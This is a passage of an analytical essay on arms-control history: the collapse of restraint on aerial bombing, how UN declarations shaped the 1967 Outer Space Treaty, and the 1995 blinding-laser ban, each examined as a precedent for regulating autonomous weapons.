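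An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. During the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people. Other belligerents bombed cities too, though they still felt a need to justify it. When France attacked German factories on a large scale in 1915, it explained that the factories were making poison gas.

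After the war, governments tried to write proper rules. In 1923 a commission of jurists produced the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and required aircraft to spare a military target if they could hit it only by bombing civilians indiscriminately. The rules were looser for towns near the front line, and governments never adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Other governments rejected the plan, some because a country could turn its airliners into bombers. Meanwhile Britain's air force built its strategy around long-range bombing because it believed this would break an enemy's morale.

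When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, claiming this was lawful because the city had defences. It was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and Hitler let no one else order terror attacks. In August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. By the end of the war, more than 20 German cities were at least 40 per cent destroyed, according to the Royal Air Force.

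Scharre and Lamberth explain the collapse by comparing bombing with poison gas, which the same countries possessed but hardly used in battle. "No gas" was a simple rule, and both sides could see at once if anyone broke it. Limits on bombing depended on where the bombs fell and what the crews were aiming at, and crews often missed.

States agreed on binding rules in 1977, in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including bombardment that treats a whole city as a single target. Earlier attempts had failed, but some of their content was still usable. In 1938 the League of Nations had condemned the bombing of civilians in terms close to those of the 1923 rules, and in 1963 a Tokyo court, ruling on the atomic bombings, held that central principles of those rules were customary law.

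These early texts probably did not cause the 1977 agreement, though. The idea that armies should spare civilians is older than aircraft, and the destruction of the intervening wars gave governments enough reason to write it down. The early rules also did not hold when interests changed, since governments abandoned restraint once they saw an advantage in bombing or wanted revenge. Practice seems to have been more durable, because armed forces came to treat civilian deaths near military targets as a normal part of air war. Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, describes high civilian casualties from the bombing and shelling of towns and blames warring parties that disregard the law. The 1977 rules give critics a standard to cite, but many of these attacks continue.

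### Four answers on when to act

People who want to influence how armies use AI disagree about what this history implies for timing.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want rules before use, while armies still have little to give up. According to Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the coalition that launched the campaign in 2013 called for "urgent action to preemptively ban lethal robot weapons". *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also urges states to act before armies depend on autonomous weapons. It examined 128 arms control agreements and counted 17 new ones with independent inspection in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. This drop shows that political opportunities close, but it is weaker evidence for acting before use, since the best-known agreements of that period limited nuclear missiles and chemical weapons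 that armies had held for decades.

The record of successful early bans is short and may suffer from selection bias, since most of the banned weapons were ones that armies didn't much want. If armies renounce only weapons they consider marginal, a later ban on explosive bullets might have worked equally well, and timing explains little. Failed attempts also tend to be forgotten. In 1899 Russia proposed a ban on submarines, which the other delegates voted down. The gas ban of the same year covered only projectiles, so when German troops released chlorine from canisters in 1915, their government argued that this was legal. A fair test would compare early and late attempts to ban equally useful weapons, but there are too few cases for the comparison to show much.

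Even Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation that favours regulating autonomous weapons, concedes in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that few states are willing to ban capabilities they increasingly see as the future of warfare.

Renic gave a more exact answer in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He expects rules to have the best chance in the viability window, the short period when a weapon is about to become usable but no army has used it. Before that, diplomats dismiss the problem as science fiction, as many did with blinding lasers until manufacturers offered them for sale. Once use looks imminent, the prospect of rapid spread gives campaigners the urgency they lacked. Renic thinks a ban adopted in this window would stigmatise autonomous weapons even if the United States and Russia stayed out. He admits that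 the laser comparison is limited, because the horror of permanent blindness set lasers apart, whereas autonomous weapons don't appear to wound people differently from other weapons.

The history of aircraft fits this view poorly. Between 1899 and 1907, bombing from the air went from a remote possibility to a likely one, and France, Germany and Italy became less willing to ban it. The prospect of imminent use alarms campaigners but also attracts armies, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how useful the weapon looks. The window for making rules may also be impossible to identify in time if autonomy arrives through many small upgrades rather than as one new product.

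The lawyers Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make that gradual arrival central to their case against a ban. They expect automation to increase step by step, as it has in missile defence, and want rules to develop alongside it. Governments would apply the existing laws of war, review each new weapon for legality, and share their standards until common codes of conduct emerge. Anderson and Waxman also think a ban could lead to more deaths, because autonomous weapons might turn out to be more precise than human soldiers. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it especially harmful to ban research before anyone knows the benefits. They still want the United States to act before expectations settle on either a sweeping ban or an absence of limits.

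The problem with relying on existing law is that each government judges its own conduct, at least at first. Germany's claim that Warsaw was a defended city shows how much room for interpretation a general rule can leave. If rules develop alongside the technology, the armies that deploy it first will have the most influence over what counts as normal. Anderson and Waxman partly recognise this, since they urge the United States to be less secretive about its weapons, but armed forces have strong reasons to keep that information secret. One argument on their side is also weaker now that autonomous weapons are no longer hypothetical. Anderson (2017) asked why states should hurry to regulate hypothetical weapons when they showed little appetite for a treaty on cyber weapons, which already existed.

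The fourth answer is that major agreement may have to wait for a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British think tank Chatham House, argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules on the most advanced AI nearly impossible for now. A disaster could change that by making the consequences of inaction too serious to accept, much as the 2008 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks. They want governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting agreements that could be adopted quickly. They point to the 2016 amendment that added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree.

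Wilkinson and colleagues themselves give the best counterexamples. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international rules or institutions, and climate change has produced commitments that fall short of the problem. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its cause is clear, when it hurts all the major powers alike, and when suitable institutions already exist. A massacre by an autonomous weapon would probably not meet these conditions, because one side would have caused it and would have reason to dispute what happened.

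They also cite Chernobyl as a disaster that forced governments to cooperate, whereas Rabitz finds that it mostly gave legal force to existing rules. Both readings can be right if a crisis affects when governments act and earlier drafts shape what they agree to. In that case, waiting for a crisis makes the early texts, including the weak ones, more important.

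## How United Nations declarations became space law

Governments agreed on a binding treaty for outer space within ten years of the first satellite, and most of its content came from earlier UN declarations that had no legal force. It is harder to show that the declarations changed what states did, because satellites were crossing borders freely before the UN had declared anything, and the only two countries then able to launch them both came to want that freedom.

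### Satellites over other countries

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, each state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Nobody had settled how high that sovereignty reached, so a government could have argued that a satellite needed permission to pass overhead, as a foreign military aircraft does.

In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme planned for 1957 and 1958. President Eisenhower's advisers also wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and they hoped that a harmless scientific satellite would first set a precedent for flying over other countries. Sputnik 1 set that precedent in October 1957, when it passed over much of the world without permission and no government protested. Four days after the launch,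 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

The silence was weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because no country could have stopped a satellite, and a government that tolerated a radio beacon had not agreed to cameras. The Soviet Union drew this distinction in 1962, when it proposed a UN declaration that would have banned using satellites to gather intelligence. It dropped the demand in 1963, when it had spy satellites of its own.

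### From declaration to treaty

Governments first wrote down general principles in the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). They agreed that international law applies in space, that all states are free to explore and use it, and that no state may claim any part of it as territory. They also called on one another to report launches for a public UN registry.

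The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) followed with a fuller text of nine principles. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States already had a private communications satellite, Telstar, in orbit. They compromised by letting companies operate if a state authorises and supervises them.

The two powers had also said that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. The UN General Assembly welcomed these statements in *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), adopted that October, and called on every state to refrain from stationing such weapons there. Both powers had practical reasons for restraint. An American nuclear test about 400 kilometres up had damaged several satellites in 1962, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control than warheads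 in orbit.

Koroma (2011), then a judge of the International Court of Justice, recounts in *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space* that governments already regarded the 1963 declaration as the basis for a future treaty. Koroma dates the negotiations from July 1966 to the General Assembly's approval that December. States began signing the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967.

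All nine principles reappear in the treaty, whose text the United Nations (2002) printed alongside the declaration in a collection of space law.

| Principle in the 1963 declaration | Article in the 1967 treaty | Change in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration for the benefit of all mankind | I | Benefit is for "all countries", whatever their level of development |
| 2. Freedom for all states to explore and use space | I | Adds free access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of scientific investigation |
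| 3. No national appropriation | II | Names the Moon, otherwise the same |
| 4. International law applies | III | Almost none |
| 5. States are responsible for national activities, including private ones | VI | "The State concerned" becomes "the appropriate State Party" |
| 6. Regard for other states' interests, and consultation before harmful experiments | IX | Adds a duty to avoid harmful contamination |
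| 7. The state of registry keeps control of its spacecraft | VIII | Covers objects landed or built on celestial bodies |
| 8. Launching states are liable for damage | VII | Almost none |
| 9. Help for astronauts in distress | V | Adds help between astronauts and warnings about dangers |

The Outer Space Treaty's rule against national appropriation shares twenty consecutive words with the General Assembly's December 1963 declaration of principles. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Article IV, follows the Assembly's October 1963 resolution almost word for word.

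The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also added new duties. Article IV, which resembles a clause in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* classes the space treaty as the second of the "nonarmament" treaties, which ban weapons from a place before anyone has put them there. States must also let other parties visit their stations on the Moon if those parties allow the same, and must consider requests to observe launches. They must tell the UN about their activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable".

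Even a small edit could have lasting effects. In April 2026, Canada's delegate was still asking which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company that works in several countries (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*).

### Instant customary law

The declarations could have bound states before 1967 under a theory that the lawyer Bin Cheng proposed in 1965. He argued that, of the two elements of customary law, only the belief in a legal duty is essential, and that practice merely helps to prove it. If so, states could create a custom in a day by expressing the same belief together, and a unanimous UN resolution could be evidence of that belief. Lawyers call this "instant" customary law.

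As Mejía-Lemos (2015) explains in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, Cheng concluded that the 1961 and 1963 resolutions on space were not binding, although people often credit him with the view that they had instantly become customary law. He thought the rule against appropriation might become custom in time if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it. He also recorded American worries about getting a treaty through the US constitutional process, which helps explain why the United States was content with a resolution.

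Some evidence suggests that states believed the principles were legally binding. In December 1963 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the UN that the principles reflected international law as its members accepted it. The Soviet delegate promised to respect them if the United States did. But a conditional promise sounds more like a bargain between two governments than a belief that the law already bound them.

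The British judge Robert Jennings called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Mejía-Lemos considers speed a side issue and finds that Cheng's central claim, that belief alone is enough to create custom, does not match how states and courts identify it. A practical objection is that governments often vote for a text because it has no legal force, and many would vote differently if votes alone created law. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, still called the legal effect of the space declarations somewhat controversial.

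The rule allowing satellites to fly over other countries can be explained without a theory of instant custom. Only two states were launching satellites, so their conduct made up nearly all the practice, and by 1963 it had been consistent for six years. Custom has no minimum duration, so six years could be enough. The same reasoning works badly for the rule against appropriation, since nobody could have occupied the Moon in 1963.

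### What the declarations added

Free overflight was already four years old when the Assembly first endorsed it, so the declarations cannot have caused it. American planners wanted free overflight before Sputnik, and Soviet objections to spy satellites ended once the Soviet Union had its own. If either power had lost interest in satellites, a resolution probably would not have preserved free overflight.

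On appropriation, the declarations came before any settled practice. Nikita Khrushchev made no territorial claim when a Soviet probe carried pennants to the Moon in 1959, but this was a single event. Shared interest again helps to explain why the powers agreed. Both were trying to reach the Moon and neither knew who would get there first, so each could accept giving up its own claim to prevent the other's. The declared wording later entered national law. In 1969, when Congress required American astronauts to plant only their own country's flag on the Moon, it specified that this was not "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". The phrase comes from the Assembly's 1963 declaration, though by 1969 the treaty also bound the United States to it.

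The declarations probably also widened the treaty. In 1966 the American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Soviet draft and the final treaty covered all of outer space, as the declaration had. Without an agreed text on liability, private companies and the return of astronauts, negotiators might well have postponed those subjects or left them out, and they could hardly have finished in five months. A treaty was possible because of the two powers' interests, but most of its content came from the declarations.

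This fits Rabitz's expectation that rules on a new technology become more binding while their content changes little. It also means the declaration's omissions carried over into the treaty.

### What the early wording left open

In the 1963 declaration, governments recognised a common interest in using space "for peaceful purposes" but did not define the phrase. Koroma argues that in the 1950s it meant non-military. He quotes an Indian delegate who said in 1962 that space should be "a kind of warless world". The United States came to read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", which allows spy satellites and military communications. Koroma finds this absurd, because chemical weapons would then be peaceful until someone used them aggressively.

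Koroma's argument is strong for the Moon, which parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes" under Article IV. It is weaker for orbit, where the treaty contains no such requirement, and Koroma himself reports that both superpowers rejected attempts to demilitarise space completely. Practice settled the meaning of the words on this point, as armed forces had been using satellites throughout the negotiations and today depend on them for navigation, communications and missile warning.

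Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. A gun, a laser or an interceptor missile is legal there unless some other rule forbids it. The Soviet space station Salyut 3 fired a cannon in orbit in 1975. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space, which they revised in 2014, but the United States objected that it would be impossible to verify and would not cover missiles launched from the ground. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for space-based missile interceptors, which Article IV does not prohibit if they carry no nuclear warheads.

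The 1963 declaration and the treaty bar states from claiming the Moon, but neither settles who owns material mined there. American law has let citizens own resources they extract in space since 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters and critics of such ownership both appeal to the same sentence of the 1963 declaration. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. Critics reply that fish replenish themselves, whereas a mine uses up the place it occupies.

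### Three late additions

Governments have tried to fill these gaps for almost fifty years. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard University, judges that neither treaties nor customary law is now a viable route to new space rules. Nearly every treaty after the first has had fewer parties than the one before it. According to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), the 1967 treaty had 116 parties by January 2025, the agreements on rescuing astronauts (1968) and on liability (1972) had 100 each, and the 1975 convention on registering spacecraft had 76.

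The Moon Agreement of 1979 had 17 parties. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requires states to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. The same UN committee that produced the earlier treaties drafted it by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Campaigners for space settlement then lobbied against it in Washington, and the United States never signed it. Neither did the Soviet Union or China. Saudi Arabia joined but withdrew in 2024.

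The Moon Agreement came late in the sequence of space treaties, but before anyone was close to mining in space. Although no company had a business to lose, governments with space programmes refused the agreement because they would have given up a possible advantage and received little in return. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, each superpower had gained something from binding the other.

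In April 2020, President Trump directed American officials to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. A few governments still support the agreement. At the April 2026 meeting, the Netherlands invited all states to ratify it, but Canada spoke of "4 core" space treaties and left out the Moon Agreement.

The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States and seven partners signed in October 2020, have attracted far more governments. Signatories affirm the 1967 treaty but also agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The United States told the April 2026 meeting that 61 countries had signed, nine of them since the previous year's session. The total had reached 76 by late September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Uzbekistan became the 77th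 signatory on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

This looks like a norm cascade. Between April and September 2026, just as signings sped up, the Artemis Accords reached 65 signatories, a third of the UN's membership and Finnemore and Sikkink's minimum for a tipping point. But the Artemis II mission flew astronauts around the Moon that April, and small countries may instead be signing to win American goodwill or a part in the programme. China and Russia, which plan their own lunar base, have not signed, and any rule on lunar mining would need China's cooperation to work.

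The Accords also show how a gap in an early treaty can favour whoever fills it later. The United States did not have to amend the treaty because it could gather supporters for its own interpretation. China's delegate argued in April 2026 that states should interpret the treaties through the UN committee. A working group of that committee is drafting recommended principles on space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the UN transcript of its report. The United States opposes any further binding agreement, so those principles will probably take the form of another declaration.

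The third addition concerns tests that destroy satellites with missiles. China carried one out in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021, and the debris can endanger other spacecraft for years. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such tests and invited others to follow. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the same pledge, including every member of the European Union. Of the four countries that have carried out these tests, only the United States has made the pledge. The General Assembly supported the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it and India abstaining.

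The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite with a missile. No state did so in the three years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because eleven years had passed between the American and Indian tests without one.

### The three tests

There was little room for an outcome other than free overflight, because both superpowers had announced satellites before anyone launched one, and no country could have shot them down. The terms of space law could much more easily have been different. At different times, one superpower or the other backed a ban on spy satellites, a government monopoly on space activity, and a treaty limited to the Moon, but none of these was adopted.

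Two kinds of feedback may help keep these rules in place. Every new satellite operator has gained from free overflight and so has a reason to defend it. The wording of the Outer Space Treaty is also supported by national laws. Article VI obliges states to supervise their companies, and many have passed laws to do so, including France in 2008 and Brazil in 2024. Malaysia's space law came fully into force in January 2025, and the country ratified the treaty that October. Changing the treaty's basic duties would mean revising those laws as well, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. These obstacles are real but moderate, and there is little record of officials citing them as their reason for staying in the treaty.

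No change in powerful states' interests has tested free overflight, because those states have only become more dependent on it. The challenge came from weaker states in 1976, when eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Other governments ignored the claim. Colombia, one of the eight, joined the treaty only recently, and the UK Government, which keeps one of the treaty's official records, lists a French objection of January 2025 to Colombia's interpretation of it.

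The rule against appropriation has been tested more strongly now that American companies want to mine the Moon. Any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice, but the United States has stayed and argued that the treaty allows mining. This is moderate evidence of lock-in. The treaty's wording has constrained how the United States argues for mining, but so far it has not required the country to give up anything it wanted.

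The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is under more direct strain. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban, arguing that the prohibition should cover all weapons in space. Russia still says that it is bound by the 1967 treaty, but if the American account is right, it is preparing to violate the ban.

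## Banning a weapon before it is used: blinding lasers

Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross started the push to ban blinding lasers, whereas the rules for outer space grew out of an understanding between the only two countries that could get there. The United States opposed the ban until weeks before governments adopted it in October 1995. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before armies depend on it.

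### The campaign

Armies use lasers to measure distances and to mark targets for guided bombs. A strong enough beam can also permanently destroy parts of the retina. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but governments rejected it in the talks that led to the CCW. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, explains that they disagreed about whether blinding caused unnecessary suffering and feared that a ban would affect lasers armies already used.

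In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the response. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected. Most of the others hardly discussed the proposal, because they thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and again found little interest.

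The ICRC then searched the military press, found signs that companies were developing the weapons, and held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Engineers and eye specialists examined what the lasers could do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding. Most participants still wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

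Governments were slow to take up the issue of blinding lasers. Many officials accepted that armies must spare civilians but found it hard to believe that the law also limits the harm armies may do to enemy soldiers in battle. The lasers were also hard to campaign against, because they don't kill and soldiers can aim them precisely.

In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW so that governments could tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments until their joint request also mentioned, in vague terms, proposals for "future Protocols". Without those words, governments might have had no forum for the proposal to ban blinding lasers.

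In September 1994 the ICRC published the brochure *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave the public victims to picture when laser weapons had almost none. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Human Rights Watch reported that year that US military lawyers had concluded it was legal to blind enemy soldiers on purpose.

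Then manufacturers began offering the weapons for sale. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device. It was officially meant to jam optical equipment, but it could blind a person permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer assume that blinding lasers were a distant prospect.

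Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May 1995, which prompted a high-level Pentagon study. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations to ban them. China had given no opinion on a protocol, but on the second day of the conference its delegate said that it was ready to negotiate. The delegates settled the text on 5 October, and the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System the same day.

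The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, this was the only one of the conference's two main tasks that it completed, because the talks on landmines had broken down.

### What Protocol IV prohibits

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons that are "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and forbids parties to transfer them to anyone. At Vienna, the delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the drafters wrote the American reading into the article. A government therefore cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function.

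The ban protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling, and equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200. Someone with that acuity cannot see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. A leading specialist told the delegates that this measure suited cataracts rather than laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

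Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, mark targets and destroy equipment. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, if these weren't designed to cause permanent harm. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of the legitimate use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption can't excuse aiming a laser at a soldier looking through binoculars, since the beam would blind the soldier and leave the binoculars intact. But the definition of banned weapons in Article 1 excludes vision through binoculars, so a government could argue the opposite.

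Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser, and these must include training their forces. Many delegations wanted a plain rule against using lasers to blind. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, so the final version places the duty on the state.

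The protocol does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that it has no provisions for inspections or sanctions. Ten states at Vienna wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

### Parties and later incidents

Protocol IV entered into force in July 1998. The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* lists 111 parties, compared with 128 for the CCW. China joined the protocol in 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until January 2009. South Korea, Iran and North Korea have not joined it.

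There is no well-documented case since 1995 of an army using a weapon designed to blind permanently, but there have been many incidents with other lasers. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at a Philippine vessel, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). The Philippines said the laser had temporarily blinded crew members, and China replied that its crew had used a hand-held device to measure distance and speed. In November 2025 Britain accused the Russian ship Yantar of directing lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft.

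None of these incidents clearly breached the protocol, because nobody has shown that the devices were designed to blind permanently. They also happened outside armed conflict, to which the CCW and its protocols mainly apply. Britain, Germany and several other parties have declared that they will observe the protocol in peacetime too, but China, Russia and the Philippines have not.

The design test leaves a practical problem with dazzlers. Doswald-Beck warns that any laser strong enough to blind someone temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. A crew that misjudged the range could therefore blind someone permanently with a lawful device, and it would be hard to prove that the crew had failed to take precautions.

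Meanwhile, armies are using far more powerful lasers against objects. In August, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reported that American forces had used one in Texas to destroy three drones belonging to a Mexican drug cartel. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) described a directive from the US Navy's top officer to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible. The protocol allows the use of lasers against objects, although a stray beam or a reflection from a burning drone could injure someone's eyes.

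### Why the ban has held

Timing is the explanation that matters most to campaigners, but starting early was not enough. The proposals of 1973 and 1986 came when the weapon was further from use, and both failed. The successful proposal came just as the weapon reached the market, which fits Renic's idea of a viability window. The US army also had less to give up at that point, because it had not yet signed a full-scale production contract for its rifle-mounted laser. A few years later it might have had thousands of them, along with trained soldiers and a manufacturer that wanted more orders.

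The claim that governments banned the weapon before anyone had used one is an exaggeration, though. British warships carried a laser dazzle sight in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck calls the only blinding laser that had been deployed. The United States sent two laser systems to the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in that war as he looked through a range-finder, and that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. An ordinary range-finder might have caused the same injury. An ICRC press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not reached the battlefield, but this overlooks the 1899 ban on gas shells.

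The narrow wording helps explain why states agreed. The ICRC had first proposed to prohibit "blinding as a method of warfare", but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular kind of laser. The wording explains less about what happened afterwards, because in two early cases restraint went further than the text required. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, although its official purpose was to jam optical equipment, which the text seems to permit. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its product before the protocol was in force.

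Low military value is probably the strongest explanation. Watts observes that a laser hits only what is in the line of sight, so it couldn't reach any targets that other weapons couldn't. A soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him instead. However, Human Rights Watch found ten active or dormant programmes in the United States alone, so at least some officials thought the weapons worth developing. But many of the systems were meant mainly for use against sensors, which armies could attack by other means. Cameras and drones have since taken over much of the observation that soldiers once did by eye, which has probably made blinding people even less useful.

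Campaigners emphasized the horror of blindness. Watts cites research showing that a laser can boil the water in eye tissue or set off a small explosion inside the eye. One researcher, blinded by accident in a laboratory, heard a popping sound before blood obscured his vision. But most governments ignored the injury in 1986, when it was just as horrible. Stigma seems to have mattered once officials believed the weapon was real, and it may explain why the Pentagon gave up a system it could have defended under the text.

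The protocol passed when it did because the United States dropped its opposition. It had been the only open opponent in January 1995, and because the CCW works by consensus, it could have blocked the protocol that October. Much of the wording of Article 1 also came from the new US policy. The Pentagon changed its position after the Human Rights Watch report, letters from Congress and a study of whether the weapons were worth having. At a press briefing that October, the Pentagon said it hoped to stop "a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". A rifle-sized laser that other countries could easily copy would have threatened American soldiers as much as anyone else's, so the United States had a selfish reason to want a ban as well as a humanitarian one.

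These explanations work better together than separately. Blinding lasers had little military value, so states gave up little by banning them. The narrow wording protected the lasers that armies needed, and stigma and publicity persuaded the last major opponent. Early action helped mainly by limiting what states had to give up.

### Lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons

The best argument against the precedent is that states gave up a marginal device, while autonomy could make many weapons more effective. Watts's study provides historical support for this argument. He compared attempts to regulate weapons from the crossbow to cluster bombs and identified six characteristics that affect whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation. He considers effectiveness probably the most important. The table lists his finding for each characteristic, how it applies to blinding lasers, and how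 it would apply to autonomous weapons.

| Characteristic | Watts's finding | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up weapons that win wars or reach new targets | Reached nothing new | Can keep attacking when jamming cuts the link to an operator |
| Novelty | Mixed record, but armies accept weapons with familiar ancestors more readily | No close ancestor | Descended from mines and homing missiles |
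| Deployment | Widely fielded weapons resist bans | Mostly prototypes | Already in use |
| Medical compatibility | States more readily restrict weapons whose wounds doctors can't treat | No treatment | Familiar wounds from bullets and explosives |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the military order nearly always reach the battlefield | Little disruption | Cheap drones threaten expensive tanks and ships |
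| Notoriety | Public disgust makes rules more likely | Strong, after the comparison with gas | Strong public campaign |

Of the criteria in Watts's theory, only notoriety clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts acknowledges that political, cultural and religious factors may outweigh a weapon's technical features, and that long campaigns eventually produced bans on landmines and cluster munitions. He adds that states may accept limits on how they use a weapon without accepting a total ban.

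In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn proposes limits on autonomous weapons modelled on Protocol IV. She points out that the protocol left range-finders and other military lasers lawful. Her equivalent would likewise prohibit only systems that select and attack human targets without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. Nunn argues from the CCW's record that early, technically clear prohibitions can steer development, while rules on weapons that armies already rely on take longer and are easier to reverse. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) also calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

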